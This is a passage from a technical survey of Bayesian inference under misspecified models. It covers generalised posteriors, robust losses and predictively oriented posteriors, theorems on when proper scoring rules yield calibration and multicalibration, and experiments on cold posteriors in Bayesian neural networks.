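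Another proposal, by Zafar and Nicholls, is to choose the smallest η that passes a posterior predictive check, which simulates new data from the fitted model and tests whether the real data look unusual beside them. Le (2026) proved in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that the check carries no information about η in some standard regressions with normal noise. With a known noise variance and a flat prior, tempering changes the spread of the coefficients but not their centre. The check compares the real data with that centre, and each simulated dataset with the coefficients that produced it. Neither comparison depends on η, so all values of η pass or fail together.

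If the noise variance is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the result of the check depends on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the data, so the choice of η is settled before any data are collected. In Le's simulations, with 80 observations, the method always chose the smallest available value, 0.1. The resulting 90 per cent prediction intervals contained 97 to 99 per cent of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as with η = 1. This is compatible with the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues, because 80 observations at η = 0.1 count as only eight. Le's exact results do not extend to informative priors, and they do not establish whether the check works in the complex language model for which Zafar and Nicholls reported promising results.

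This theory is harder to apply to neural networks because many settings of a network's parameters can give the same predictions, so the posterior need not concentrate around a single best setting. McLatchie and colleagues state that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions, so their theorem cannot show whether the learning rate matters for these networks.

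## Posteriors built on other losses and on predictive performance

Tempering changes how much weight the data get, but the posterior still scores each hypothesis by log loss. Some statisticians replace log loss with a loss that suits the task better. Others keep log loss but apply it to the mixture's forecast instead of its members' forecasts, which does more to repair miscalibration.

### Bayes' rule as an optimisation

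Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, treat the posterior as the answer to a minimisation problem. Someone who has seen the data must choose a set of weights Q over the hypotheses. The weights should favour hypotheses with low loss, but they should not move far from the prior without good reason. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

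(average of L(h) under Q) + (KL divergence between Q and the prior),

where L(h) is the total log loss of hypothesis h, and the second term is the average under Q of log(Q(h)/prior(h)). Rearranging the sum shows why. It equals the KL divergence between Q and the distribution with weights proportional to

prior(h) × exp(−L(h)),

plus a constant that does not depend on Q. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and exp(−L(h)) is the likelihood, so the minimum is at Bayes' rule.

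In this view, a posterior becomes so certain because the KL penalty for moving all the weight to one forecaster is fixed, while the expected reduction in average loss grows with the number of cases. With forecasters A and B and an even prior, moving all the weight to B adds a penalty of 0.693 and reduces the average loss by an expected 3.85 after 200 cases and 38.5 after 2,000.

Bissiri and colleagues chose KL divergence as the penalty so that the posterior would be the same whether someone processes all the data at once or in batches, using each posterior as the prior for the next batch. They proved that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL divergence has this property.

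### Replacing the log loss

Nothing in the minimisation requires L(h) to be a log loss. With any other loss, the solution is a generalised posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × exp(−w × total loss),

where w is a positive number that sets the scale of the loss. A tempered posterior is the special case with log loss and w = η.

One reason to change the loss is to learn only what the task needs. Someone who wants the median of a population can use the absolute error |θ − x| without modelling the whole distribution. Bissiri and colleagues applied this approach to survival times and genetic markers from 918 patients with colon cancer. Their loss used only the order in which events occurred, so they did not have to model how the underlying risk changes over time, which a full Bayesian analysis would require. For the markers with the strongest associations,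 the results broadly agreed with those of a conventional test.

The loss can also be the classification error. Jewson credits Jiang and Tanner with proving that this improves predictions from misspecified logistic regressions. Using classification error also addresses the problem in Grünwald and Langford's counterexample, where log loss was a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

Another reason is to limit the influence of outliers. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few observations to which a hypothesis gives almost no probability can outweigh all the others. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue that the influence of such observations is often out of proportion to the practical stakes. If a forecaster gives probability zero to an event that happens once in a thousand cases and is otherwise accurate, the forecaster's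 KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Yet if the benefits of every decision lie between 0 and 1, acting on these forecasts lowers the average benefit by at most 0.002 compared with acting on the true probabilities.

A popular alternative is the density power divergence, also called the β-divergence. If a member of the class gives outcome x the density f(x), its loss is

−(1/β) f(x)^β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ f(y)^(1+β) dy.

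The integral runs over all possible outcomes, including those that did not occur, and keeps the rule proper. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes equivalent to log loss. Larger values of β protect more against outliers because each observation's influence is weighted by a power of its density, as *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences* (2017) explains.

Suppose 90 per cent of readings come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and 10 per cent from one with mean 10 and the same variance. The class contains the normal distributions with mean θ and variance 1. Under log loss the best θ is the overall mean, 1, which describes neither group well. With β = 0.5, a reading five units from θ has 0.2 per cent of the weight of a reading at θ, and the best θ is within a millionth of 0.

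Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the distant readings are instrument errors. If they are, the robust loss has recovered the right answer. If they are real, the chosen member assigns almost no probability to a tenth of future outcomes. Its 95 per cent forecast interval contains about 86 per cent of outcomes, so it is still overconfident, though less so than the member that log loss selects, whose interval contains 75 per cent.

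Robust losses also have drawbacks when the model is correct. Jewson and colleagues note that these losses give a wider posterior than the standard one for the same amount of data. If the loss has an upper limit, the prior also matters more, because all very bad hypotheses score about the same, so the data hardly distinguish between them.

### The posterior still settles on one member

A generalised posterior, like a standard one, normally concentrates on a single member of the class. That member is the best under the new loss, which may not be the best under log loss. For example, the more extreme version of B did better than A on the Brier score but not on log loss. Neither predictor gives calibrated forecasts for the two halves separately.

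In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) used standard Bayesian inference to fit a straight line to noisy data generated from a sine wave. As the sample grew from 15 to 250 points, the posterior's uncertainty narrowed around one line, although no straight line can follow the wave. A different loss might select a different line, but it would not remove this misfit.

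Choosing w is also difficult. Doubling a loss does not change which member is best, but it doubles the log odds that the data contribute. With squared error and normal noise of known variance σ², setting w = 1/(2σ²) recovers the standard posterior, but many losses have no such reference point. Bissiri and colleagues met this problem when they grouped sixteen southern US states by their votes in presidential elections. Two reasonable ways of setting the scale gave w = 0.0036 and w = 0.0012. This threefold difference is substantial, although they describe the value as quite stable. Data that multiply the odds by 10 at the lower value multiply them by 1,000 at the higher.

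Jewson and colleagues argue that robust divergences avoid this problem because the standard formula for each divergence fixes its size, so w can be 1. This is not fully convincing for the density power divergence, whose size depends on the units of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100. This adds a constant to the log loss, which doesn't affect the posterior, but with β = 0.5 it divides the density power loss by 10, so the same data would move the posterior's log odds a tenth as far. According to Jewson's later review, the scale of a general loss needs calibrating, usually by the same kinds of methods that set a learning rate.

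### Scoring the mixture instead of its members

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change a different part of the minimisation. Here are the two objectives:

Generalised posterior: w × (average under Q of each member's total loss) + KL divergence from the prior

Predictively oriented posterior: w × (total loss of the mixture's forecasts) + KL divergence from the prior

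In both cases Q is the set of weights to be chosen. The difference matters a great deal when different members of the class explain different parts of the data. Suppose half the data come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1), and the class again contains the distributions N(θ, 1). The table compares the expected loss per observation for two ways of distributing the weight. It leaves out the KL term, which matters less as data accumulate.

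| Weight on θ | Average log loss of the members | Log loss of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Half at −2, half at 2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |

Each of the outer members predicts its own cluster well and the other very badly, so the members' average loss is high. Standard Bayes therefore settles near θ = 0, between the clusters, where observations are few. Its 95 per cent forecast interval contains only about 48 per cent of outcomes. The mixture of the two outer members matches the true distribution exactly, and the predictively oriented posterior moves towards that mixture.

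With the two forecasters, standard Bayes likewise moves all the weight to B, while the predictive objective gives the weight of 0.625 that makes the mixture calibrated. Stacking, an older method, would also find this weight. It combines a list of fitted models using the weights that give the best forecast on held-out data. Predictively oriented posteriors extend this idea from a short list of models to all the parameter values of a model, and add a prior.

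McLatchie and colleagues also discuss more closely related methods. Earlier machine learning methods used similar objectives with log loss, but approximated both the objective and the posterior. Dropping the KL term gives nonparametric maximum likelihood, a classical technique that can put all its weight on a few isolated parameter values and may have no unique solution.

### What the theorems promise

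McLatchie and colleagues compare the two kinds of posterior when both use the same scoring rule. Their theorems assume independent data, a prior that gives enough weight to good members or mixtures, and some technical conditions on the score.

If some mixture predicts better than every single member, the predictively oriented posterior has a better expected score once the sample is large enough, and its forecasts approach those of the best mixture. This condition generalises what Grünwald and van Ommen called bad misspecification. The eventual advantage equals the gap between the best member and the best mixture, which is 1.37 per observation for the two clusters but small for a model that is only slightly wrong.

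If the class contains the truth, the difference between the two methods' expected scores shrinks to zero. However, with the weighting that the theory recommends, the proven bound on the error in a parameter shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times. The slower rate comes from the cautious weighting, which would slow a generalised posterior too.

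McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under log loss, forecasts become calibrated in the limit if some mixture of members equals the true distribution, a case they call convex recovery. A forecast region with a stated probability of 95 per cent will then contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time. If no mixture equals the true distribution, the forecasts generally remain miscalibrated, although they may be close to calibrated.

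Convex recovery is a demanding condition because averaging can only produce forecasts between those of the members. It can moderate an overconfident forecaster such as B, but it cannot sharpen underconfident ones. If the class contained A and a forecaster C that gives 0.6 and 0.4, no mixture would reach the true 0.75 and 0.25. The best mixture would be C alone, which is still miscalibrated. Similarly, if every model in a class assumes too much noise, averaging them only widens the forecasts.

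The promised advantage also applies only to the chosen score. A better log loss for the mixture doesn't ensure an accurate average prediction, as Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment showed.

### Experiments with predictively oriented posteriors

The simulation results are consistent with the theorems. In one simulation, McLatchie and colleagues divided a square into quadrants, with labels that were fixed in two quadrants and random with equal odds in the other two. They fitted logistic regression, in which each model has one straight decision boundary, to 1,000 points. The standard Bayesian posterior concentrated on a single boundary and gave confident forecasts where the labels were random. The predictively oriented posterior kept several boundaries, and the average of their forecasts was close to the true probabilities.

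The strongest evidence from real data comes from predicting the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at different wavelengths. Most redshifts are low, but a few are very high. The standard posterior's forecast intervals were overconfident at stated levels above 90 per cent. The predictively oriented posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss on held-out data. Both methods used a regression with normal noise of a fixed size, which describes such skewed data poorly. The experiment therefore shows that the predictively oriented posterior can compensate for a bad noise model, but not that it outperforms a regression with a more suitable one.

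McLatchie and colleagues also suggest reading the posterior as a clue to what a model lacks, but such readings need caution. They fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance as the only input. The standard posterior for the effect of distance had one narrow peak, while the predictively oriented one had two. They offer two groups of golfers as one possible explanation. But the data include only distances and whether each putt succeeded. A mixture of two curves gives a single success rate at each distance, and one curve of a different shape could give exactly the same rates. The two peaks are a sign that a single logistic curve fits poorly, but we cannot tell from these data whether the reason is two groups of golfers or one curve of a different shape.

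A second example, on house prices in Boston, has a similar problem. The predictively oriented posterior again had two peaks and predicted better than the standard one. McLatchie and colleagues link the smaller peak to expensive districts surrounded by cheaper ones. They also report that the cluster of high prices exists because the dataset caps values at $50,000. A posterior fitted to describe the data will also describe artefacts of how they were recorded. In the example with a tenth of the readings near 10, the predictively oriented posterior under log loss would put about a tenth of its weight near 10, even if those readings were instrument errors. A robust loss would ignore them, so the two remedies can have opposite effects.

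The method takes a lot of computation because the posterior has no explicit formula, even in simple models. McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a set of interacting points, between 16 and 256 in most experiments, that move through the parameter space over thousands of steps. They say that simple versions of this algorithm need careful tuning and are infeasible for high-dimensional problems. The method also lacks the property that led Bissiri and colleagues to KL divergence, because the old posterior and a new observation are not enough to work out the new posterior.

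### Whether the pseudo-true member is worth learning

Bissiri and colleagues, like Jewson and colleagues, defend learning about the best member of a wrong class. In their view, a person first defines "best" by choosing a loss, and the prior and posterior then express beliefs about which member is best. This gives the posterior a clear meaning even when every member is false, but it does not make the best member the answer to the person's original question.

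Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, make this point for economics, where parameters such as the average effect of a treatment on a population often have a meaning outside the model. Economists may have several indirect ways to estimate this effect. The estimates agree if the treatment affects everyone equally, but otherwise differ even with unlimited data. The pseudo-true value is then a weighted compromise between them and need not equal the average effect.

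Andrews and colleagues ask when a Bayesian with unlimited data would still become certain of the pseudo-true value. They find priors that lead to this certainty, but a Bayesian who holds one assumes before seeing the data that misspecification is negligible, and considers any error larger than the data require extremely unlikely. When the estimates conflict, the Bayesian therefore concludes that the true value is the one that minimizes the model's error.

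This conclusion is fragile. Suppose someone gives 99.9 per cent of their prior weight to negligible misspecification and 0.1 per cent to a broad range of possible errors. If the data show a clear conflict, nearly all the posterior weight moves to the broad prior, because the conflict was far more probable under it. The person then stays uncertain about the true value however much data there is. Andrews and colleagues prove that this happens for any positive weight on the broad prior, in the limit where the other prior's expected error shrinks to zero.

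They propose an interval that widens as the conflict grows. In the simplest case, with k equally weighted estimates of one quantity, it is the ordinary t-interval for their mean, computed as if the estimates were k observations. If three methods give effects of 4, 5 and 6, the pseudo-true value is 5 and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.5 to 7.5. An interval based on sampling error alone would shrink to the point 5 as the amount of data grew.

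The wider interval also depends on the assumption that, after suitable weighting, errors in the model are zero on average and equally likely in every direction. If all three methods overstate the effect for the same reason, their close agreement will produce a narrow interval in the wrong place. The method also needs more estimates than unknowns, because a single estimate can't reveal any conflict.

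The objection is weaker when the goal is prediction, because forecaster B has a lower log loss than A whatever B's probabilities mean. But the objection applies fully to anyone who treats a predictor's parameters as facts about the world, as with the coin that a posterior wrongly identified as a nickel.

### Building a better model instead

A more direct response to a wrong model is to improve it. If the class included mixtures of two normal distributions, the standard Bayesian posterior for the two clusters would concentrate on the true mixture, and the usual guarantees would apply. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the problems that generalised posteriors address, but warns that flexible models can take a lot of computation, be hard to interpret, and still be wrong.

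McLatchie and colleagues make a related case for keeping the simple model. A mixture model with M components has M times as many parameters, plus weights, and needs priors for both the weights and the number of components. The components often have no meaning. McLatchie and colleagues' method keeps the original parameters, such as the effect of distance on a putt, and needs a prior only for those. This is convenient, but it matters less when someone can say what the simple model leaves out. A golf dataset that identified the players would allow a direct test of the two-group explanation, which no posterior over the original parameters can provide.

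The two approaches can also work together. White and colleagues studied how a contaminant spreads through porous ground, using equations that simplify the physics. They added adjustable corrections to the equations and fitted these along with the other parameters, using a predictively oriented objective. They report better uncertainty estimates and less biased parameter estimates than standard methods gave. The corrections reduce the model's error, and the predictive objective keeps the posterior from becoming too certain despite the error that remains.

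## Theorems on when proper scoring rules give calibration

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, but both give the miscalibrated forecaster B a better score than the calibrated forecaster A. Using a proper scoring rule does not alone ensure that the best-scoring of several wrong forecasters is calibrated. That depends on which alternatives the hypothesis class contains.

### A calibrated model that logistic regression rejects

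*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case in which a standard method fails. Half of the cases have the label 0 and a value x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have the label 1 and a value x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The label is therefore always 0 when x is below −1, always 1 when x is above 1, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in between.

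Logistic regression gives label 1 the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b))),

which is a smooth S-shaped curve in x. With unlimited data, log loss is lowest when b is 0 and a is about 1.45. The table compares some of the resulting forecasts with the true frequencies.

| x | Forecast for label 1 | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

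The model is overconfident inside the overlap and underconfident outside it. Setting a and b to zero would give a constant forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, so the class contains a calibrated member. But its expected log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the miscalibrated curve. Błasiok and colleagues point out that logistic regression does not always give well-calibrated forecasts, although the user guide of scikit-learn, a programming library, said that it does so by default because it optimises log loss.

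The miscalibration is easy to repair by going outside the class. Replacing every forecast below 0.19 with 0, every forecast above 0.81 with 1, and everything in between with 0.5 matches the true probabilities exactly and lowers the log loss to 0.347. Logistic regression can't produce this solution because no S-shaped curve has two steps.

### Calibration means that no relabelling helps

A relabelling, or post-processing function, replaces each forecast with a number that depends only on that forecast. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss. A loss is strictly proper if only forecasting the true probability minimises its expected value.

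To prove this, suppose the predictor is calibrated, and consider all the cases to which it gives probability v. A fraction v of them turn out true, so no other single number would have a lower average loss on these cases. This holds for every v, so relabelling the predictor's probabilities cannot lower its average loss.

Now suppose the predictor is miscalibrated, so that when it forecasts some value v, the fraction of cases that turn out true is a different number, c. Because the loss is strictly proper, relabelling v as c lowers the loss on those cases. The loss on all other cases is unchanged, so the total loss falls.

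Relabelling B's forecasts of 0.9 as 0.75 and its forecasts of 0.1 as 0.25 improves B. No relabelling can improve A, because A always gives the same forecast and is right on average. The condition is local. It compares a predictor only with relabelled versions of itself, so a predictor can satisfy it and still be far from the best available.

### When calibration is only approximate

Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so the useful question is whether a small possible improvement implies a small calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues answer it using two quantities that both involve 1-Lipschitz correction functions η, meaning that the corrections for two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. This excludes abrupt relabellings, which would be hard for a neural network to compute.

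The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss from changing each forecast f to f + η(f), where the new forecast must still lie between 0 and 1. The smooth calibration error is the largest possible average of

(y − f) × η(f),

where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and η takes values between −1 and 1. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated predictor. The theorem states that

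(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

Both bounds come from expanding the square. Adding η(f) to the forecasts changes the expected squared loss by

−2 × average of (y − f)η(f) + average of η(f)².

The last term is never negative, so the loss can fall by at most twice the smooth calibration error. For the other bound, take the η that attains the smooth calibration error, call that error s, and use s × η as the correction. The first term is then −2s² and the second is at most s², so the loss falls by at least s². (Cutting off any forecast that leaves the range from 0 to 1 only lowers the loss further.)

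B has a smooth calibration error of 0.06 and a post-processing gap of 0.0225, which lies between the bounds of 0.0036 and 0.12. These bounds are wide, but Błasiok and colleagues give examples showing that neither constant can be improved.

Log loss needs a modified version of the theorem. Suppose a predictor predicts 0 when the true probability is 0.1 and 1 when it is 0.9. Its smooth calibration error is only 0.05, but its log loss is infinite, so relabelling its predictions can reduce the loss without limit. The version for log loss therefore applies the corrections to the log odds, log(f/(1 − f)), and similar bounds hold. This also suits neural networks, which usually compute log odds and convert them to probabilities in the last step. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the bounds to more than two outcomes to study language models.

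*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small smooth calibration error does not protect everyone who uses the forecasts. A forecaster who says 0.499 before every yes and 0.501 before every no has a smooth calibration error of about 0.0005, because the forecasts are so close to a calibrated 0.5. Yet someone who bets on yes whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 loses every bet, while betting the opposite way would win every time. Adding a little random noise to the forecasts before acting on them partly solves the problem. With noise of up to 0.02 in either direction, the bettor loses only about half the time, much as with a constant forecast of 0.5.

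### Selection when the class contains the corrected forecaster

A hypothesis class is closed under relabelling if it contains every relabelled version of each of its members. The best member of such a class must be calibrated, because otherwise the class would contain a relabelled version with a lower loss. Decision trees are closed under relabelling if each leaf can take any probability, but logistic regression is not.

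If the class of A and B were closed in this way, it would contain the corrected B, whose expected log loss is 0.092 lower than the original's. Starting from even odds, the expected log odds after 200 cases are about 18.5 in favour of the corrected version, or roughly 100 million to 1. The same updating that moves the posterior towards a miscalibrated B in the small class would therefore move it towards a calibrated one in the larger class.

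The larger class can still be misspecified. Suppose that in the group where B predicts 0.9, half the cases are certain to be yes and the other half are coin tosses, and that no member of the class distinguishes the two halves. The class then doesn't contain the truth, but the corrected B is still calibrated and scores better than the original.

A complexity penalty does little harm to calibration if relabelling predictions adds little to the penalty. Błasiok and colleagues consider a learner that minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, where relabelling raises the complexity by at most 1. The selected predictor's post-processing gap is then at most λ, since otherwise a relabelled version would have a lower penalised loss. Its smooth calibration error is at most √λ, so λ = 0.0001 guarantees an error of at most 0.01.

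These theorems concern expected loss on the whole population, but a learner sees only a sample. The difference matters in Grünwald and Langford's counterexample, where the class contains a calibrated version of each classifier but the posterior still favours a badly miscalibrated one. That classifier made no errors on the sample, so no relabelling would have reduced its loss there by more than a trivial amount.

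*$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) extends the theorem to finite samples. The bound adds terms for imperfect optimisation and for the risk of overfitting. This risk is larger for richer classes and shrinks with more data. The paper also examines kernel methods, which build a predictor from similarities between data points. Closure holds for the Laplace kernel with a single input, but fails for the Laplace kernel with several inputs and for the Gaussian kernel. A guarantee still holds in those cases, but the error shrinks more slowly as data accumulate.

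### Why large networks may qualify and small-data classifiers did not

A few extra layers let a deep network compute a smooth relabelling of its predictions, although deep networks are not closed under every relabelling. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this explains why many modern networks are well calibrated. If a simple relabelling would noticeably reduce a network's loss on new data, its developers could get the same benefit by adding layers and retraining. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, might also have found the improvement already. They stress that this second idea is speculative and have no proof that it holds for networks trained in practice.

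The argument requires low loss on new data, and networks can minimise training loss without achieving it. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to distinguish cars from trucks using 10,000 synthetic pictures, which it saw 100 times each. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies, on both the training pictures and new ones. Early in training, this error was below 0.05 on both sets, although the network still misclassified more than 20 per cent of the new pictures. Later, the calibration error fell towards zero on the training pictures but rose on the new ones until it nearly equalled the share misclassified.

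This happens because a network that classifies every training picture correctly can keep lowering its log loss by moving its forecasts closer to 0 and 1. It is then calibrated on the training pictures, where it is always right. On new pictures it is just as confident, so its calibration error approaches its error rate. When Carrell and colleagues gave a network fresh pictures throughout training, its calibration error on new pictures stayed at about 0.05 or below, even while it still made many mistakes.

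"The Calibration Generalization Gap" concludes that the gap in calibration between training and new data is usually no larger than the gap in error rates. This is an empirical pattern with known exceptions, but it fits past results well. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found to be overconfident in 2017 had memorised small datasets, whereas later networks trained on far more data were often well calibrated.

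However, developers do miss some easy improvements. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split a network's loss on held-out data into calibration error, which relabelling can remove, and refinement error, which it can't. In an image classifier, the two errors were lowest at different stages of training, so stopping when the total loss was lowest, as developers often do, minimised neither. They instead stopped when refinement error was lowest and then corrected the calibration, which gave a lower loss on new data across several kinds of network and data. This is direct evidence that ordinary training had not exhausted the gains from relabelling.

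### Recalibrating a trained predictor

Recalibration uses data held back from training to choose a relabelling of the forecast probabilities. Temperature scaling, a popular method, multiplies all the log odds by one constant. For B the right constant is exactly 1/2, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, and so a forecast of 0.9 into 0.75. Temperature scaling corrects the forecasts because it halves the log odds that B gives to events, whereas tempering the posterior with a learning rate of 1/2 halves the log odds between A and B as hypotheses.

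Recalibrating with a single constant isn't always enough. In the logistic regression example, temperature scaling would achieve nothing, because it can only change the slope a, which is already at its best value. Isotonic regression can relabel the forecasts in any way that keeps their order, so it could fit the two steps that the S-shaped curve lacks.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) provides theoretical support for isotonic regression. It measures miscalibration by the most that anyone could gain from relabelling the predictions, under any bounded proper loss. No finite amount of data is enough to estimate this quantity reliably if all 1-Lipschitz relabellings are allowed, but estimation is feasible if only order-preserving ones are. The standard algorithm for isotonic regression then finds a single relabelling that does nearly as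 well as the best order-preserving one for every such loss.

### What a calibrated predictor can still get wrong

Calibration doesn't make a predictor informative, as A shows. Large networks can have the same defect in a milder form. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimated how much true probabilities vary among cases that receive the same forecast. Vision and language networks showed substantial variation even after recalibration, and for one image network, ConvNeXt, this variation added more to the loss than miscalibration did.

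The guarantee also applies only to the distribution on which the loss is low. If the frequency of yes in the first half later drops from 75 to 60 per cent, the corrected B's forecast of 0.75 becomes miscalibrated, and the theorem does not limit the error.

Calibration also does not reveal hidden variables. In the earlier example, where the posterior favoured a nickel when the coin was a quarter, relabelling would add both a nickel and a quarter that land heads at the true rate of 75 per cent. Both would be perfectly calibrated, and no number of tosses could distinguish them. Similarly, the theorem does not distinguish between two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways.

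### Calibration within groups

A is calibrated overall but wrong about each half of the cases. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection of possibly overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The method repeatedly finds a group with biased forecasts and corrects those forecasts.

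Ordinary loss minimisation can sometimes produce multicalibration. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the network with n nodes that has the lowest squared loss. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, that network is multicalibrated to within √α on all groups that a network with k nodes can identify. With k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, α is 0.01 and the result fails for at most 10,200 network sizes.

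The proof uses the fact that one network can incorporate another. If the best network of size n is biased on some group by more than √α, adding a small network that detects the group and corrects the forecasts gives a network with about k more nodes and a squared loss lower by more than α. The best achievable squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop this much only a limited number of times. A small penalty on network size avoids the sizes at which such a drop occurs.

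Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically produces fairness. They assume that the learner finds nearly the best network of its size, and they don't prove that gradient descent does so. The tolerance also applies to the whole population, so small groups get little protection. A tolerance of 0.1 allows the average forecast to be off by 0.2 in a group that makes up half the population, and by any amount in a group that makes up a tenth.

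Experiments give mixed results on whether ordinary training is enough for multicalibration. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on tables, images and text, with 10 to 20 groups per dataset. For simple neural networks trained on tables, the algorithms did not improve on ordinary training in the worst-calibrated group, but they could help with large vision and language models. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary training often falls short. The disagreement may come partly from the second paper's use of linear models for tables, because linear models lack the flexibility that the theorems require.

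Jin and colleagues correct a trained predictor with a set of small decision trees that take its forecast and the group memberships as inputs. They prove that the result is nearly multicalibrated if running the procedure again would barely reduce the squared loss, and they found that this condition held on every dataset they tried. The condition is again local, but the corrections can now depend on the group as well as the forecast.

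More recent work studies the difficulty of multicalibration, or calibration within groups. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proved that a method already in use at web scale steadily reduces multicalibration error on its training data, but found that it must stop early to do well on held-out data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that halving the error takes about eight times as much data if the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks. For ordinary calibration, or multicalibration with a fixed number of groups, halving the error takes about four times as much data.

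Someone also has to choose the groups. Hansen and colleagues note that nearly any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated on some group, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. Requiring calibration on every conceivable group would therefore amount to requiring a perfect predictor.

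## Experiments with tempered posteriors in neural networks

The theorem showing that the learning rate barely matters in large samples does not cover neural networks, so researchers have had to study the effects of tempering on them by experiment. In the best-known result, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that networks predicted better when the data were weighted more heavily than under Bayes' rule (*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*). This contradicts the advice behind SafeBayes, which is to learn more slowly.

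### A posterior over networks

Ordinary training finds one good setting of a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian neural network instead has a posterior over all possible settings, and its forecast is the predictive mixture of the corresponding networks. Nobody can compute this mixture exactly, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the amount of computation required as a persistent obstacle even for approximations.

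The usual approach is to draw a sample of networks from the posterior and average their forecasts. Wenzel and colleagues drew theirs from the distribution

posterior weight of w ∝ exp(−U(w)/T), where U(w) = total log loss of w − log prior weight of w.

Here w is a setting of the weights and T is the temperature, with T = 1 giving Bayes' rule. The sampler resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step it estimates the slope of U from a small batch of examples, moves the weights downhill with momentum, and adds random noise proportional to √T. The noise keeps the weights moving through the posterior instead of settling at a minimum of U. For image classification, the sampler went through the training data 1,500 times and saved a network every 50 passes after the first 150, which gave 27 networks to average.

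A temperature below 1 produces a cold posterior. At T = 0.1, every observation counts ten times, and the prior is also raised to the tenth power. With a normal prior centred on zero, this is the same as using a learning rate η of 10 and dividing the prior variance by ten.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues tested two networks. The first, ResNet-20, classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy and log loss improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1 and were still better than at T = 1 when the temperature was as low as 0.0001. Calibration error and the Brier score improved too. The second network judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive, and did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, both did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

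Wenzel and colleagues list earlier papers that had used cold posteriors, one of them because of a programming mistake, and knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network did well at T = 1. This is awkward for the Bayesian approach, because T = 1 should give the best forecasts on average if the prior and the likelihood are right. The poor results at T = 1 therefore meant that the prior, the likelihood or the sampler was wrong.

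### Was the sampler at fault?

To check their sampler, Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the prior and the model, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. They compared the sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that uses the whole training set at every step and corrects simulation errors by accepting or rejecting each proposed move. Both methods did best at T = 1, though the networks had only ten units per layer. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size from 32 to 256 did not remove the advantage of temperatures below 1.

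In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of realistic size, using 512 of Google's specialised processors. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the sampled networks' combined predictions had better accuracy and log loss than those of an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On the film reviews, they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated.

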